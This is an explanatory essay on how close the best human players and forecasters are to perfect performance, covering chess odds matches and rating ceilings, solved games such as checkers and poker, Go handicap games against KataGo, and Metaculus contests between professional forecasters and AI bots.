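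In forecasting, "far beyond" means a modest gain. By Alexander's rough estimates, a forecaster at the limit would move a prediction market at 50% by only 4 to 12 percentage points. Still, Alexander calls forecasting a "great test case" because it draws on so many human abilities. If AI forecasting levels off at the top human level, Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research, at least in the near term. If it keeps improving, AI could also pass the best humans in other skills. Alexander expects to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

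*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that people mistake the limits of human ability for limits that nothing can exceed. Its example is predicting a protein's shape, where human performance stalled at about 40% accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. Speed was not the obstacle in that case or in mathematics, where AI has proved results that people had worked on for years. The paper also objects to comparing AI with people who use AI. In its chess example, the former champion Garry Kasparov argued from 1998 until at least 2017 that a person and a computer together beat the best computer alone, but according to the paper, the person had stopped helping by about 2013.

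These examples show that people can be far from the limit without knowing it. But the reply's claim that both of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions are already failing goes too far. Its evidence on forecasting is that AI has passed the median member of the public and was projected to match superforecasters by mid-2027. AI probably matched them sooner, but Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that it would not *meaningfully outperform* trained people. The reply's evidence on persuasion is a debate experiment, which measured opinions rather than harmful actions, and cases that linked chatbots to suicides. Those cases do concern actions against self-interest, but they can't show that a chatbot persuades better than a person.

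Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he predicted that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics was a large part of the reason. In 2023 a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but by the autumn of 2026 AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's caveat that there is very little evidence so far that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. He replies that AI solved the prize problem without that ability.

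Others who take the possibility seriously disagree about timing. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that before 2029 an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%.

### From games to tasks with little feedback

The weakest step in the argument is generalizing from games to other fields. A chess program can play itself millions of times and learn at once who won. A forecaster of American presidential elections gets one result every four years and can't rerun the election. Some readers of Alexander's draft raised this objection. He agreed that forecasting is much harder for AI to learn, but said he was using chess to ask how close the best people come to optimal play, which is a separate question from how hard it is to build a better player.

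Chess shows that people can study something for centuries and still be far from perfect, and in fields with less feedback they may be even further. But chess involves no chance, so we can't use the gap between a grandmaster and perfect play to estimate how much of an election forecaster's error comes from chance.

Room above the top experts would also matter little in practice if no AI could reach it. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) say that learning from few examples is one of the areas where people keep a decisive advantage, so current AI is poorly placed to learn where feedback is scarce. Patel accepts in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and ahead only in some fields with plenty of checkable measures of success. He expects AI to get ahead in the other fields too,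 because better learning methods carry over from one field to another. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and it also worked for images. Cindy Wu, one of the critics he answers, objects that most of the work is turning a vague goal into a measure that AI can improve on without gaming it.

### Why headroom may depend on the task

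An intermediate view is that there is no general answer. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* questions whether minds can be ranked on a single scale with people as the benchmark, as Yudkowsky's line assumes. Margondai and colleagues write that AI quickly passed expert baselines on well-specified tasks, while people remain ahead in long-run reliability and on novel problems. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that the speedup may not extend to work that is harder to check.

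Three features of a task are supposed to predict a large AI lead: checkable results, little chance, and quick, inexpensive trials. Chance lowers the limit on performance for both people and machines, while the other two features affect how fast anyone can approach that limit. Mathematics has all three features. Forecasting has checkable results, but it involves a lot of chance and events can't be repeated. In protein design, a laboratory can check the result, but each trial takes time and money, so both people and AI could still be far below the limit.

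The two sides disagree on several questions that evidence could settle:

1. How much of the best forecasters' error is irreducible?
2. Does AI progress level off near the best human performance, or continue at the same pace as it did in chess?
3. Are people still far from the best possible play in games with chance and hidden cards?
4. Does more computing time produce better judgments, or only more of them?
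5. Can AI pull ahead where feedback is slow or expensive, as in laboratory work?
6. Can AI persuade people much better than skilled human persuaders, and does its advantage survive when giving in would cost the listener something?
7. Does an AI lead hold against the best teams with simple tools and enough time, or only against individuals working alone?

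## Chess: how far the best players are from perfect play

Most estimates put the rating of perfect chess between 3500 and 4000. Magnus Carlsen reached the highest human rating, 2882, in May 2014, according to the computer scientist Kenneth Regan in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*. By those estimates, the best human players are about 600 to 1,100 points below perfect play. A player rated 600 points below an opponent should score about three points in 100 games, and a player rated 1,100 points below should score about one point in 560 games.

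Handicaps give a more concrete figure. In a slow, serious game, the best players could probably match today's engines if they started with an advantage worth about 2.4 pawns, a little less than a knight. Both figures are rough, and the ratings are less certain than they look.

### Ratings since Deep Blue

Regan rates players by the quality of their moves as well as by their results. Judged by its moves, Deep Blue played at a rating of 2850, give or take 190, in its 1997 match against Garry Kasparov. Kasparov's moves in the match rated only about 2585, though his highest official rating was 2851. Engines are now much stronger than both.

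| Year | Player | Rating | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Deep Blue | 2850 ± 190 | Quality of moves against Kasparov |
| 2005 | Hydra | 3160 ± 115 | Quality of moves against Michael Adams, whom it beat 5½–½ |
| 2006 | Rybka | 2902 | Engine rating list |
| 2014 | Magnus Carlsen | 2882 | Games against people |
| 2016 | Stockfish 7 | 3354 | Engine rating list |
| 2020 | Best engine | 3558 | Engine rating list |
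| 2026 | Stockfish 19 | 3905 | Engine rating list, which fixes this value |

AI Impacts used the 2006 and 2020 figures, and the last figure is Pohl's. Stockfish's rating is about 1,000 points higher than Carlsen's, but the two ratings come from separate pools of players, and the number of notable serious games between people and computers over forty years is only in the low hundreds. The last known win by a person against a top engine under normal tournament conditions was in November 2005, so there has been very little evidence since then of how the two scales compare.

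Ratings also differ between engine lists. *When Data Serves Turkey* (2016), a blog post by Regan, gives Stockfish 7's rating on one list as 3354. A year later, the website of a leading engine competition showed no engine above 3230. Some of the apparent rise from 3354 to 3905 may therefore come from a change of scale.

### Giving away a rook

Odds games can measure an engine's lead by the handicap needed to make the match even. If the engine still wins without a knight, the organiser can take away a rook, and so on. Before Elo ratings, players ranked one another by the handicap each would need against the strongest player, according to ChessBase's *Komodo 9 odds matches against GMs* (2015).

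The fair handicap has grown quickly. The chess master and programmer Larry Kaufman wrote in *The Dzindzi* that when he joined the Rybka team in 2007, the goal was for the engine to give a grandmaster one pawn and the first move in serious play. Rybka drew such a match 4–4 the next year. In 2015 the engine Komodo gave two pawns to a grandmaster rated 2464 and lost.

By 2025, special versions of the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero were playing with far larger handicaps than that in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes for the whole game. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost 14–2 to a version without a knight and 9½–4½ to one without a rook, according to Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. In an even faster match, he could only draw with a version that had no queen.

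Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* lets readers compare fast and slow games at the same handicap. The blitz results are from games against grandmasters in the world's top 50. Strong club players and masters played the slow games for prize money at a chess club in Jerusalem in November 2025.

| Rook odds | Blitz | Classical |
|---|---|---|
| Human's thinking time | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move |
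| Opponents' average rating | 2714 | 2166 |
| Leela's results | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Leela's score | 44.5 out of 59 | 22 out of 31 |
| Performance rating | 2909 | 2321 |

A performance rating is the rating at which a player's expected score would equal the score actually achieved. Solving the Elo formula for the rating difference gives

performance rating = R + 400 × log₁₀(points won / points lost)

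where R is the opponents' average rating. In blitz, Leela won 44.5 points and lost 14.5, so its lead was 400 × log₁₀(44.5/14.5) = 195, and 2714 + 195 = 2909. In the classical games the lead was 400 × log₁₀(22/9) = 155, which gives 2321.

Leela moved at blitz speed in both cases, so the difference of nearly 600 points mostly reflects human thinking time. A player with 90 minutes does about as well against the bot as someone rated 600 points higher does with three minutes. Grandmasters could therefore avoid many of their blitz errors if they had more time, and only the errors that remain after long thought show how far human understanding falls short.

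The usual estimate of the difference between blitz and classical play is about 500 points, and the Leela Chess Zero team suggests that odds games widen it. There are too few games to be sure, and chance alone could put the true difference anywhere from about 450 to 730 points. In addition, 12 of the 17 people who faced rook odds in Jerusalem were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players' official ratings often lag behind their strength. If these players were better than 2166, Leela's classical rating should be higher and the difference smaller.

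Winning with an extra rook still took very good play. Everyone who beat Leela had an accuracy of at least 97%, as measured by Stockfish on the chess site Lichess, and some players lost with over 90%. The team estimates that rook odds in a classical game would be fair for someone rated about 2400, and knight odds for someone rated about 2600. There is much less evidence for the knight-odds estimate, since the event included only two games at those odds. Leela won both, one of them against the top-rated player, rated 2463.

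### Queen for knight, and two knights

In March 2026 the Leela Chess Zero team offered $300 to the first strong titled player to win a 30-game blitz match against a bot that starts without its queen, while the human starts without a knight (*Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess*, 2026). With three minutes a game and no added time, the bot scored over 86% in its first 300 games, mostly against international masters, the rank below grandmaster. The organisers then allowed an extra second a move. Several grandmasters still failed before Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2700, won by 20 to 14 after losing the first day. At this slower speed, the bot performed at about 2600 on the official human rating scale.

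The next challenge began later that month, against a bot playing without either of its knights, a slightly larger handicap. Kacper Drozdowski, an international master who had failed to beat the queen-for-knight bot, had just beaten this one convincingly in test games with the extra second. In the slow games in Jerusalem, the bot without knights won one game, drew three and lost one, for a performance rating of only 1743. Three of the five games were against children of 12 or 13 who were probably better than their ratings, and the team thinks a fair opponent would be rated closer to 2000.

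### Better chess or better traps

An odds match tests both the skill of finding good moves and the skill of finding moves that a person is likely to answer badly. The second matters more for an engine that starts a rook down, because every move loses against correct play and the engine can win only if its opponent makes mistakes. A player who knew only the true result of every position would have no reason to prefer one move to another.

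The Leela bots are good at this by design. Kaufman writes in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the project began when a member of the Leela team suggested a setting called contempt. Contempt makes an engine play as if its opponent were weaker, so it keeps the game complicated. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* explains that the developers also trained the bots against networks that imitate human players.

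This specialisation seems to explain much of the recent growth in handicaps. In 2020, Komodo gave knight odds to the grandmaster David Smerdon in games of 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move, and lost 5–1. About five years later, Leela's knight-odds bot played the grandmaster Alex Lenderman at the same speed, and won 19 games, drew 3 and lost 2. Lenderman started playing too fast after ten games, but that can hardly explain the whole difference. Ordinary engines also improved over those years, but the Leela team expects its odds bots to keep improving much faster than is possible in standard chess.

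Some chess programmers doubt that fast odds games prove anything, since people make silly mistakes when they are short of time. In Kaufman's *Queen for Knight challenge* thread (2026), one asked for games of half an hour or more. Kaufman agreed that the bots would perform several hundred points lower at long time limits, but said that people lose partly through blunders and partly because the bot gradually outplays them. At full queen odds, though, a loss usually requires a fairly obvious blunder.

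Nobody can lose from a winning position without making mistakes, so each Leela win at rook odds shows that the human gave back at least a rook's worth of advantage. People probably make bigger mistakes against an engine whose moves are chosen to provoke them than against each other. The handicap is therefore a good measure of how badly an engine can beat people, but it probably exaggerates how far their normal play is from perfect.

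Casual games online exaggerate it further. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning move on to a bigger handicap, while those who lose keep trying. Players also tend to copy the bot's fast pace even when they have plenty of time.

### The handicap in slow games

Queen-for-knight odds, which engines value at about 5.2 pawns, seem inconsistent with the claim that top players need only about 2.4. Engines value two missing black pawns at about 2.0 pawns, a missing knight at about 2.8 and a missing rook at 3.7. In *What is the biggest odds that engines will be able to beat*, Uri Blass, who organised the Jerusalem event, guessed that the fair handicap for top players in a classical game lies between two black pawns and a knight, a range whose midpoint is 2.4 pawns.

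Kaufman (2024) had reached a similar view in *Navara vs Leela Knight Odds Match*. Nakamura had lost 6½–1½ to Komodo at two-pawn odds in 15-minute games. Kaufman reasoned that people play roughly a class better in classical games, so two pawns would be a viable handicap there only against a top-ten player. This is consistent with the Leela team's estimate that a player rated 2600 would score 50% at knight odds. If that is right, a player rated 2800 should win comfortably at those odds, so the fair handicap for the very best players must be less than a knight.

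Speed explains most of the remaining difference. By one rule of thumb, a three-minute game needs about twice the handicap of a slow one. Doubling 2.4 pawns gives 4.8, which falls between rook odds, where Nakamura lost, and queen for knight, where Xiong won. Blass also expected top players to learn from an even match and do better in a rematch. Xiong's recovery from a losing first day is a small example.

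Measuring human errors directly gives a similar figure. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth used a strong engine to judge the moves in large numbers of human games. By this measure, a player rated 2700 loses an average of about 0.057 pawns per move, or 2.3 pawns over forty moves, while a player rated 2200 loses about 3.5 over forty moves. The agreement with the handicap may be partly luck, because the method adjusts the size of errors in one-sided positions and the engine itself makes mistakes.

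### Extrapolating to zero error

The same data give an estimate of the ceiling. Regan and Haworth fitted a straight line to the ratings and errors of human players:

rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average error per move

Extending the straight line fitted to human players' errors and ratings gives a rating of 3571 for a player who makes no errors. This assumes that the line stays straight far beyond those players' ratings, and that the engine Rybka 3, which judged the moves, identified errors correctly. Regan later acknowledged that the method really measures similarity to Rybka 3, and that it probably can't distinguish well between players rated above about 3100.

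*When Data Serves Turkey* used two newer engines, Komodo 10 and Stockfish 7, to judge moves, and estimated that perfect play would rate 3200 at most. The engines' own published ratings were higher, at 3337 and 3354. No player can be better than perfect, so either the line relating rating to error bends near zero error or the human and engine rating scales don't match.

Another measure is how often a player chooses the move an engine ranks first. Extending the trend in human games to a 100% match gives a rating above 5000, which is probably much too high for perfect play. Even two leading engines pick the same move in only about three positions out of four, often because several moves are equally good, so a perfect player wouldn't match any engine all the time.

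### Why draws cap the scale

Nearly everyone who studies chess believes that it is a draw if both sides play perfectly, as researchers have proved for draughts. If so, even a perfect player can't force a win against an opponent who avoids losing mistakes. Regan shows how this limits the rating scale. Suppose that today's best engine, with a rating of R, would draw a share d of its games against a perfect player and lose the rest. Its score would be d/2, and the Elo formula would put the perfect player's rating at

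R + 400 × log₁₀((2 − d)/d)

| Share of games the engine draws | Perfect player's lead in rating points |
|---|---|
| 90% | 35 |
| 50% | 190 |
| 10% | 510 |
| 2% | 800 |

The last row also applies to people. If a grandmaster rated 2800 could draw one game in fifty against perfect play, the ceiling would be about 3600, close to the estimate from move quality. On Pohl's scale, where Stockfish 19 is rated 3905, the ceiling would be about 4100 if Stockfish drew half its games against perfect play, and about 3940 if it drew 90%. Nobody knows the right percentage, because there is no perfect player to test against.

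In August 2026, ChessBase's co-founder argued that nothing will ever exceed an Elo rating of 4000, because a strong enough player can always draw (Friedel, *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, 2026). That is a good reason to expect a ceiling, but it doesn't show where the ceiling is, and Friedel gives no calculation for 4000. A reader replied with an extrapolation from around 2010. Engines draw more often as they get stronger and have more time, and following this trend to its end gave a ceiling of about 3800. The reader now thinks 3700 may be closer.

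Draws between human players have also become more common. *AI-powered mechanisms as judges* (2024) shows their share growing in world championship matches since 1886, and all 12 classical games of the 2018 match were drawn. This fits the belief that good play leads to a draw, but it is weak evidence of perfect play, because cautious players also draw often.

Estimates of the rating of perfect play differ partly because they use different scales. Friedel's 4000 and Regan and Haworth's 3571 start from different rating pools, so the 429-point difference may not mean much. Extrapolations also go wrong easily when the nearest data are a thousand points from the rating being estimated.

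Perfect play also has no single rating, because several moves usually keep a drawn position drawn, and a perfect player could choose any of them. One who chose at random would draw with many weaker opponents. One who chose the moves that people find hardest to answer would win far more games and have a higher rating. A perfect player's rating therefore depends partly on skill at setting traps and on who the opponents are.

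### What would narrow the estimates

Endgame tables contain perfect play for positions with up to seven pieces. Researchers could run an engine without the tables and count how often it turns a draw into a loss. Even a grandmaster can do badly on this kind of test with only four pieces on the board. In 1978 the computer scientist Ken Thompson used a table to defend with a king and rook against the grandmaster Walter Browne, who had a king and queen. Perfect play wins the rook within 31 moves, and the rules allowed Browne 50. Regan recounts that Browne failed at the first attempt, studied the position at length, and then took the rook on the fiftieth move.

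For full games, testers could match the best engine against a copy of itself with ten or a hundred times as long to think. If the copy with more time hardly ever won, the engine would probably be close to perfect play, unless both copies had the same blind spots. Regan describes early experiments of this kind with Thompson's program Belle. It gained about 200 rating points at first for each extra move by either side that it looked ahead, then gained less at greater depths.

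Matches between different engines help reveal the blind spots. In spring 2026, Stockfish won its 19th title in TCEC, a leading engine championship, by beating an engine called Reckless (Chessdom, *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*). The score was 59–41 (Blass, 2026, *TCEC S29 Superfinal*), which implies a lead of about 63 Elo points. The two engines may be close because both are near perfect play, or because their developers use similar methods.

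Slow odds matches against the best players would connect the human and engine rating scales. One participant in Blass's discussion cites estimates that a missing knight is worth about 800 rating points and a missing rook about 1,250. The Leela team puts a fair opponent at 2600 for knight odds and 2400 for rook odds, so these estimates would place Leela at about 3400 or 3650 on the human scale. A few dozen classical games at knight and two-pawn odds, with prizes large enough to attract players rated above 2700, would show which figure is closer.

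## Go, poker and solved games

Researchers have computed perfect play in some games simpler than chess, which shows how close the best human players had come to it. The best checkers player was very close, while top Othello and Go players were further away.

### Checkers and Othello

A weak solution of a game gives the result of perfect play from the starting position, and a strategy that guarantees each side at least that result. A strong solution gives the best move in every legal position, including those that no sensible player would reach.

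Checkers, or English draughts, has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta had dozens of computers working on it almost continuously from 1989, and announced in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that perfect play leads to a draw. The team built a database of the correct result for every position with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the start of the game until the lines of play reached the database. The game is now weakly solved, and the team's program, Chinook, can no longer lose.

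Marion Tinsley, the greatest checkers champion, had come close to that standard. He beat an earlier version of Chinook in 1992 and withdrew from a rematch in 1994, according to IEEE Spectrum's *checkers solved* (2007). The 1992 score was four wins, two losses and 33 draws. Tinsley almost certainly made at least one mistake that turned a draw into a loss in each of the two games he lost, or about 5% of the total. The true rate may be higher, since Chinook was not yet perfect and could have failed to exploit other mistakes.

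Even so, checkers masters had shared some errors for generations. According to Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence*, they believed for 97 years that White always won a particular position, until Chinook proved them wrong in less than a second.

In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) weakly solved Othello, a game of flipping the opponent's discs on an 8 × 8 board, and showed that it is also a draw with perfect play. Takizawa used alpha-beta search, which stops examining a move once it finds a reply that makes the move worse than another available one. People had been further from perfect at Othello than Tinsley was at checkers. In 1997 the program Logistello beat the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, by six games to none, though a perfect player would not have lost any.

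People easily mistake strong play for perfect play. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna, 2024) reports that the two top programs for Awari, a game in which players sow seeds around a board, chose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time when researchers compared them with a complete solution. People had assumed that both programs were almost perfect.

### Poker and exploitability

In poker the players can't see each other's cards, and a predictable player is easy to beat. A perfect strategy therefore has to mix its choices at random in the right proportions. A strategy's quality is measured by its *exploitability*, the average amount per hand it would lose to an opponent who knew the strategy and played the best possible counter-strategy. The two players take turns as dealer, which cancels out the dealer's advantage, so a perfect strategy has an exploitability of zero.

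Suppose, for example, that a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 points per round. The player's exploitability is therefore 0.25. A player who chooses all three equally often has an exploitability of zero.

In 2015 Bowling, Burch and colleagues announced in *Heads-up Limit Hold’em Poker is Solved* that they had "essentially weakly solved" a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Their program played against itself and, after each round, shifted its probabilities towards the choices that would have worked out better. It had to do this for about 14 trillion situations.

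The final strategy has an exploitability of just under 0.001 big blinds per hand (the big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the stakes). A perfect opponent who played 200 hands an hour against it, 12 hours a day for 70 years, would play about 61 million hands and win about 60,000 big blinds on average. The standard deviation from luck over that many hands is about 39,000 big blinds. Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved because even a lifetime of play would not reliably show that the strategy was imperfect.

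Luck can also hide a much larger difference in skill. Suppose one player wins an average of 0.05 big blinds per hand from another. With a $10 big blind and 200 hands an hour, that averages $100 an hour. But the result of a single hand varies by about 5 big blinds. Over N hands, this variation grows with the square root of N, while the expected lead grows in proportion to N.

| Hands played | Expected lead (big blinds) | Standard deviation from luck | Chance that the better player is ahead |
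|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 50 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 158 | 62% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 500 | 84% |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 1,581 | 99.9% |

After 1,000 hands of poker, or five hours, the weaker player is still ahead more than a third of the time. So in games where chance plays a large part, a near-tie in a short contest is weak evidence of equal skill.

Nobody can calculate how exploitable the best human players were, because that would require knowing how often they would make each choice in every situation. But a program could beat them without playing perfectly. Polaris narrowly beat a team of professionals in 2008. Researchers later calculated that a perfect opponent could have won about a quarter of a big blind per hand from it, while a player who folds every hand loses only three times as much.

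### How many stones the best Go player needs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board to surround territory. The program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 and Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017. Another program, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, according to Facebook AI (2019). The weaker player can be given a handicap of extra stones on the board at the start. As in chess, a handicap gives a better idea of the gap.

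In July 2026 the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games in Seoul against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, with a two-stone handicap. The handicap is worth about 17 points of territory, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes these conditions as an attempt to make the chances roughly equal.

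Shin started a fight early in the first game and lost badly. Shin won the second by 4.5 points with an opening that quickly filled a large part of the board with a known pattern, which left KataGo less room to catch up. Shin won the third by 11.5 points, according to Live in the Future's *The World’s Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI*, and said afterwards that beating AI on even terms is impossible for now.

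With only three games, Shin's true chance of winning at this handicap could be anywhere from about 10% to 99%. Live in the Future subtracts Shin's winning margins from the value of the handicap to estimate KataGo's underlying lead, which comes to 13.5 points in the second game and about 7 in the third. But it acknowledges that this calculation is imprecise. A player who is ahead, for example, will often give up a few points to keep the position simple.

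Before programs became strong, Go players used to say that a top professional would need a three-stone handicap against God. Shin's result is compatible with that guess. KataGo is weaker than a perfect player, and KataGo Books shows that even on a 7 × 7 board its quick judgments contain errors that a longer search corrects. Shin would presumably need a larger handicap to play evenly against a perfect player, or against KataGo with more time.

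A program only two stones stronger than its opponent can still win nearly every even game, because tiny errors add up over a whole game. If the two-stone match was about even, Shin's moves lost about 17 points more than KataGo's over roughly 120 moves, or 0.14 points a move. At this level a single point matters a great deal. White normally receives extra points for moving second, and a competitive player's home computer estimated White's chance of winning at 44% with 6.5 extra points and 60% with 7.5 (tuesdaybornwhale, in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*).

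KataGo also did little to trick its opponent. Shin noted that it avoids gambles even when it is behind, whereas the chess programs that start without a rook rely on setting traps. A Go program built for handicap games might be able to give Shin more than two stones.

### Programs that are superhuman on average

Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, beat KataGo repeatedly in 2023 without handicap stones, although PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* later called Shin the first human to defeat it.

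Pelrine used a weakness that researchers had found by training a second program to beat KataGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that this program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat it. The program steered games into unusual positions where KataGo failed to detect that a large group of its stones was in danger. The same method worked against other top programs. Pelrine said an intermediate amateur could learn it, according to Asia Business Daily's *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI*.

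KataGo's developers added examples of these positions to its training, but Wang and colleagues found that the core weakness remained. Later work, which Scientific American covered, tested three defences: training on such positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the original attack, but none withstood newly trained attackers, which mostly used variations of the same attack.

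These results depend on whether performance is measured on average or in the worst case. An Elo rating measures average performance against the opponents a player meets. Exploitability measures performance against the opponent best suited to beat that player. KataGo is far above people in Elo but did very badly on exploitability. The solved poker strategy is almost perfect in the worst case, but it doesn't adjust to exploit a weak opponent's habits, so another strategy could win more money from beginners.

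For an AI system that reads medical scans, the average may be the more important figure, because nobody is looking for mistakes to exploit. Fraudsters do look for them in a system that screens payments, so the average may matter less there.

### Whether professionals learned from the programs

If top professionals had been close to the limit, strong programs would have had little to teach them. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, looked for such learning in 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. (The lead author is Minkyu Shin, not the champion.) They used a Go program to estimate the chance of winning after each human move and after the program's own choice, and scored the human move as

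decision quality = 100 − (win rate after the program's move − win rate after the human's move)

If the program's move gives a 54% chance of winning and the human's gives 51%, the score is 97. Average quality stayed about level for 66 years, then began to rise after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017. Professionals also began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues measured this novelty as 60 minus the number of the first move that produced a sequence not in their records. New moves were worse than familiar ones on average before AlphaGo, and better afterwards. The researchers concluded that AI had helped people make better decisions partly by encouraging them to try new ideas.

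The blogger tuesdaybornwhale, a competitive player, disagrees. The study covers only the first 60 moves of games that usually last about 240, and an earlier paper by a related group found no improvement after move 60. Professionals play most of the opening from memory, so they may have memorised the program's usual patterns without getting better at the decisive part of the game.

Shin and colleagues had tested this explanation and found that the quality of play also improved after a game had left known sequences, where memory should no longer help. But the blogger tuesdaybornwhale replies that Go players memorise patterns in one corner at a time, not whole boards. One of the blogger's own practice games became "new" at move 7, which gave it a novelty score of 53, but both players were still using memorised patterns at move 36.

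This is a strong objection to the claim about creativity, but the evidence that later play did not improve is weaker. As tuesdaybornwhale explains, a one-point mistake early in the game can cut the chance of winning by 10 to 20 percentage points, while the same mistake in a nearly decided game hardly changes it. Many games are lopsided by the later stages, so the measure could miss real improvement there. Counting points lost per move would be a better test.

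Professional Go players' performance stayed level for 66 years, then improved within a few years once they had a better player to copy. They had not reached their limit during those 66 years, even in openings they had studied all their lives.

### What games can show about other work

The mistaken beliefs about checkers and Awari are a good reason to distrust experts' impressions of how close they are to perfect, in games or elsewhere. The size of the gap in games is a less reliable guide to other fields, partly because it varies even between games, from Tinsley's occasional mistakes to Murakami's six straight losses. Games also turn small differences in quality into large differences in results, because a slight advantage can win the whole game. A lead of 0.14 points a move is decisive in Go, but a doctor whose diagnoses are slightly better than a colleague's helps only slightly more patients.

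Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argues that the techniques behind the company's AlphaGo system prepared the way for work on real scientific problems (Hassabis, 2026, in *From games to biology and beyond*). That is evidence that learning methods carry over from games to other fields, but it doesn't show how far AI could surpass the best human experts in those fields.

Poker is closer to forecasting than Go is, because it combines skill with chance and hidden information. But the odds of every card in poker are known, so researchers can calculate exactly how much of a result is luck. They can't do this for an election, because nobody knows all the chance events that could decide it, or their odds.

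## How AI forecasters compare with the best human forecasters

By late 2026, AI systems had roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about world events, but had not shown a clear lead. Most of the evidence comes from Metaculus, which runs live contests between professional forecasters and bots, and from ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which compares AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024.

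### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus picks its professional forecasters for their record on the site and for how clearly they explain their forecasts. In the spring 2026 contest, Metaculus gave ten of them three days to answer each of 99 questions about the following weeks and months. They could see one another's forecasts and discuss them. The bots answered during the last hour and a half, without access to the human forecasts. For the bot team, Metaculus chose the ten bots with the best scores on 198 other questions, so a bot couldn't make the team through luck on the 99 shared questions.

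The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. If the professionals gave 70% to an event that happened and the bots gave 63%, the score is 100 × ln(0.9), or −10.5. The first four results in the table are from Metaculus's 2025 analysis, and the last two are from its spring 2026 and summer 2026 analyses.

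| Contest | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval | Significant lead for professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −7 to 6 | No |

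For the summer contest, Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935, meaning two equally good teams would finish at least this far apart about 94% of the time. The interval in the last row is a rough calculation from that p-value.

In mid-2025, when professional forecasters assigned a 70% probability to the outcome that occurred, the bots typically assigned it about 57%. By spring 2026, the bots' figure had risen to about 69%. The change between spring and summer is too small to show that the bots were still catching up.

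This near-tie is fairly good evidence that the bots and the professionals are close in skill. Combining the two 2026 contests, with more weight on the more precise one, gives an average of about −1 and an interval from about −4 to 2. This means that when the professionals give 70% to the outcome that occurs, the bots typically give between 67% and 71.5%. The two sides could be level, but a large lead for either is unlikely.

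The professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but when the bots won, they often won by a larger margin. The bot team was ahead on numerical questions, such as the price of gasoline, and behind on yes/no and multiple-choice ones, though there were too few questions of each type to be sure.

Individual professionals have kept more of an advantage. In spring, nine of the ten professionals outranked every bot. In summer, four professionals did, and professionals took six of the top ten places. Small teams of bots seem to be more accurate than a single bot. In spring, the top bot scored −4.51 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weaker bots makes a team worse, and a team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08.

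The bots' improvement since 2025 came partly from better models and partly from better software around them. In the second quarter of 2025, a bot that gave OpenAI's o3 model only some news and a short prompt finished second out of 96. In spring 2026, the best bot of this kind finished 18th out of 173. Leading bots now run several searches and combine several forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's analyses and other research, estimates that such software improved forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

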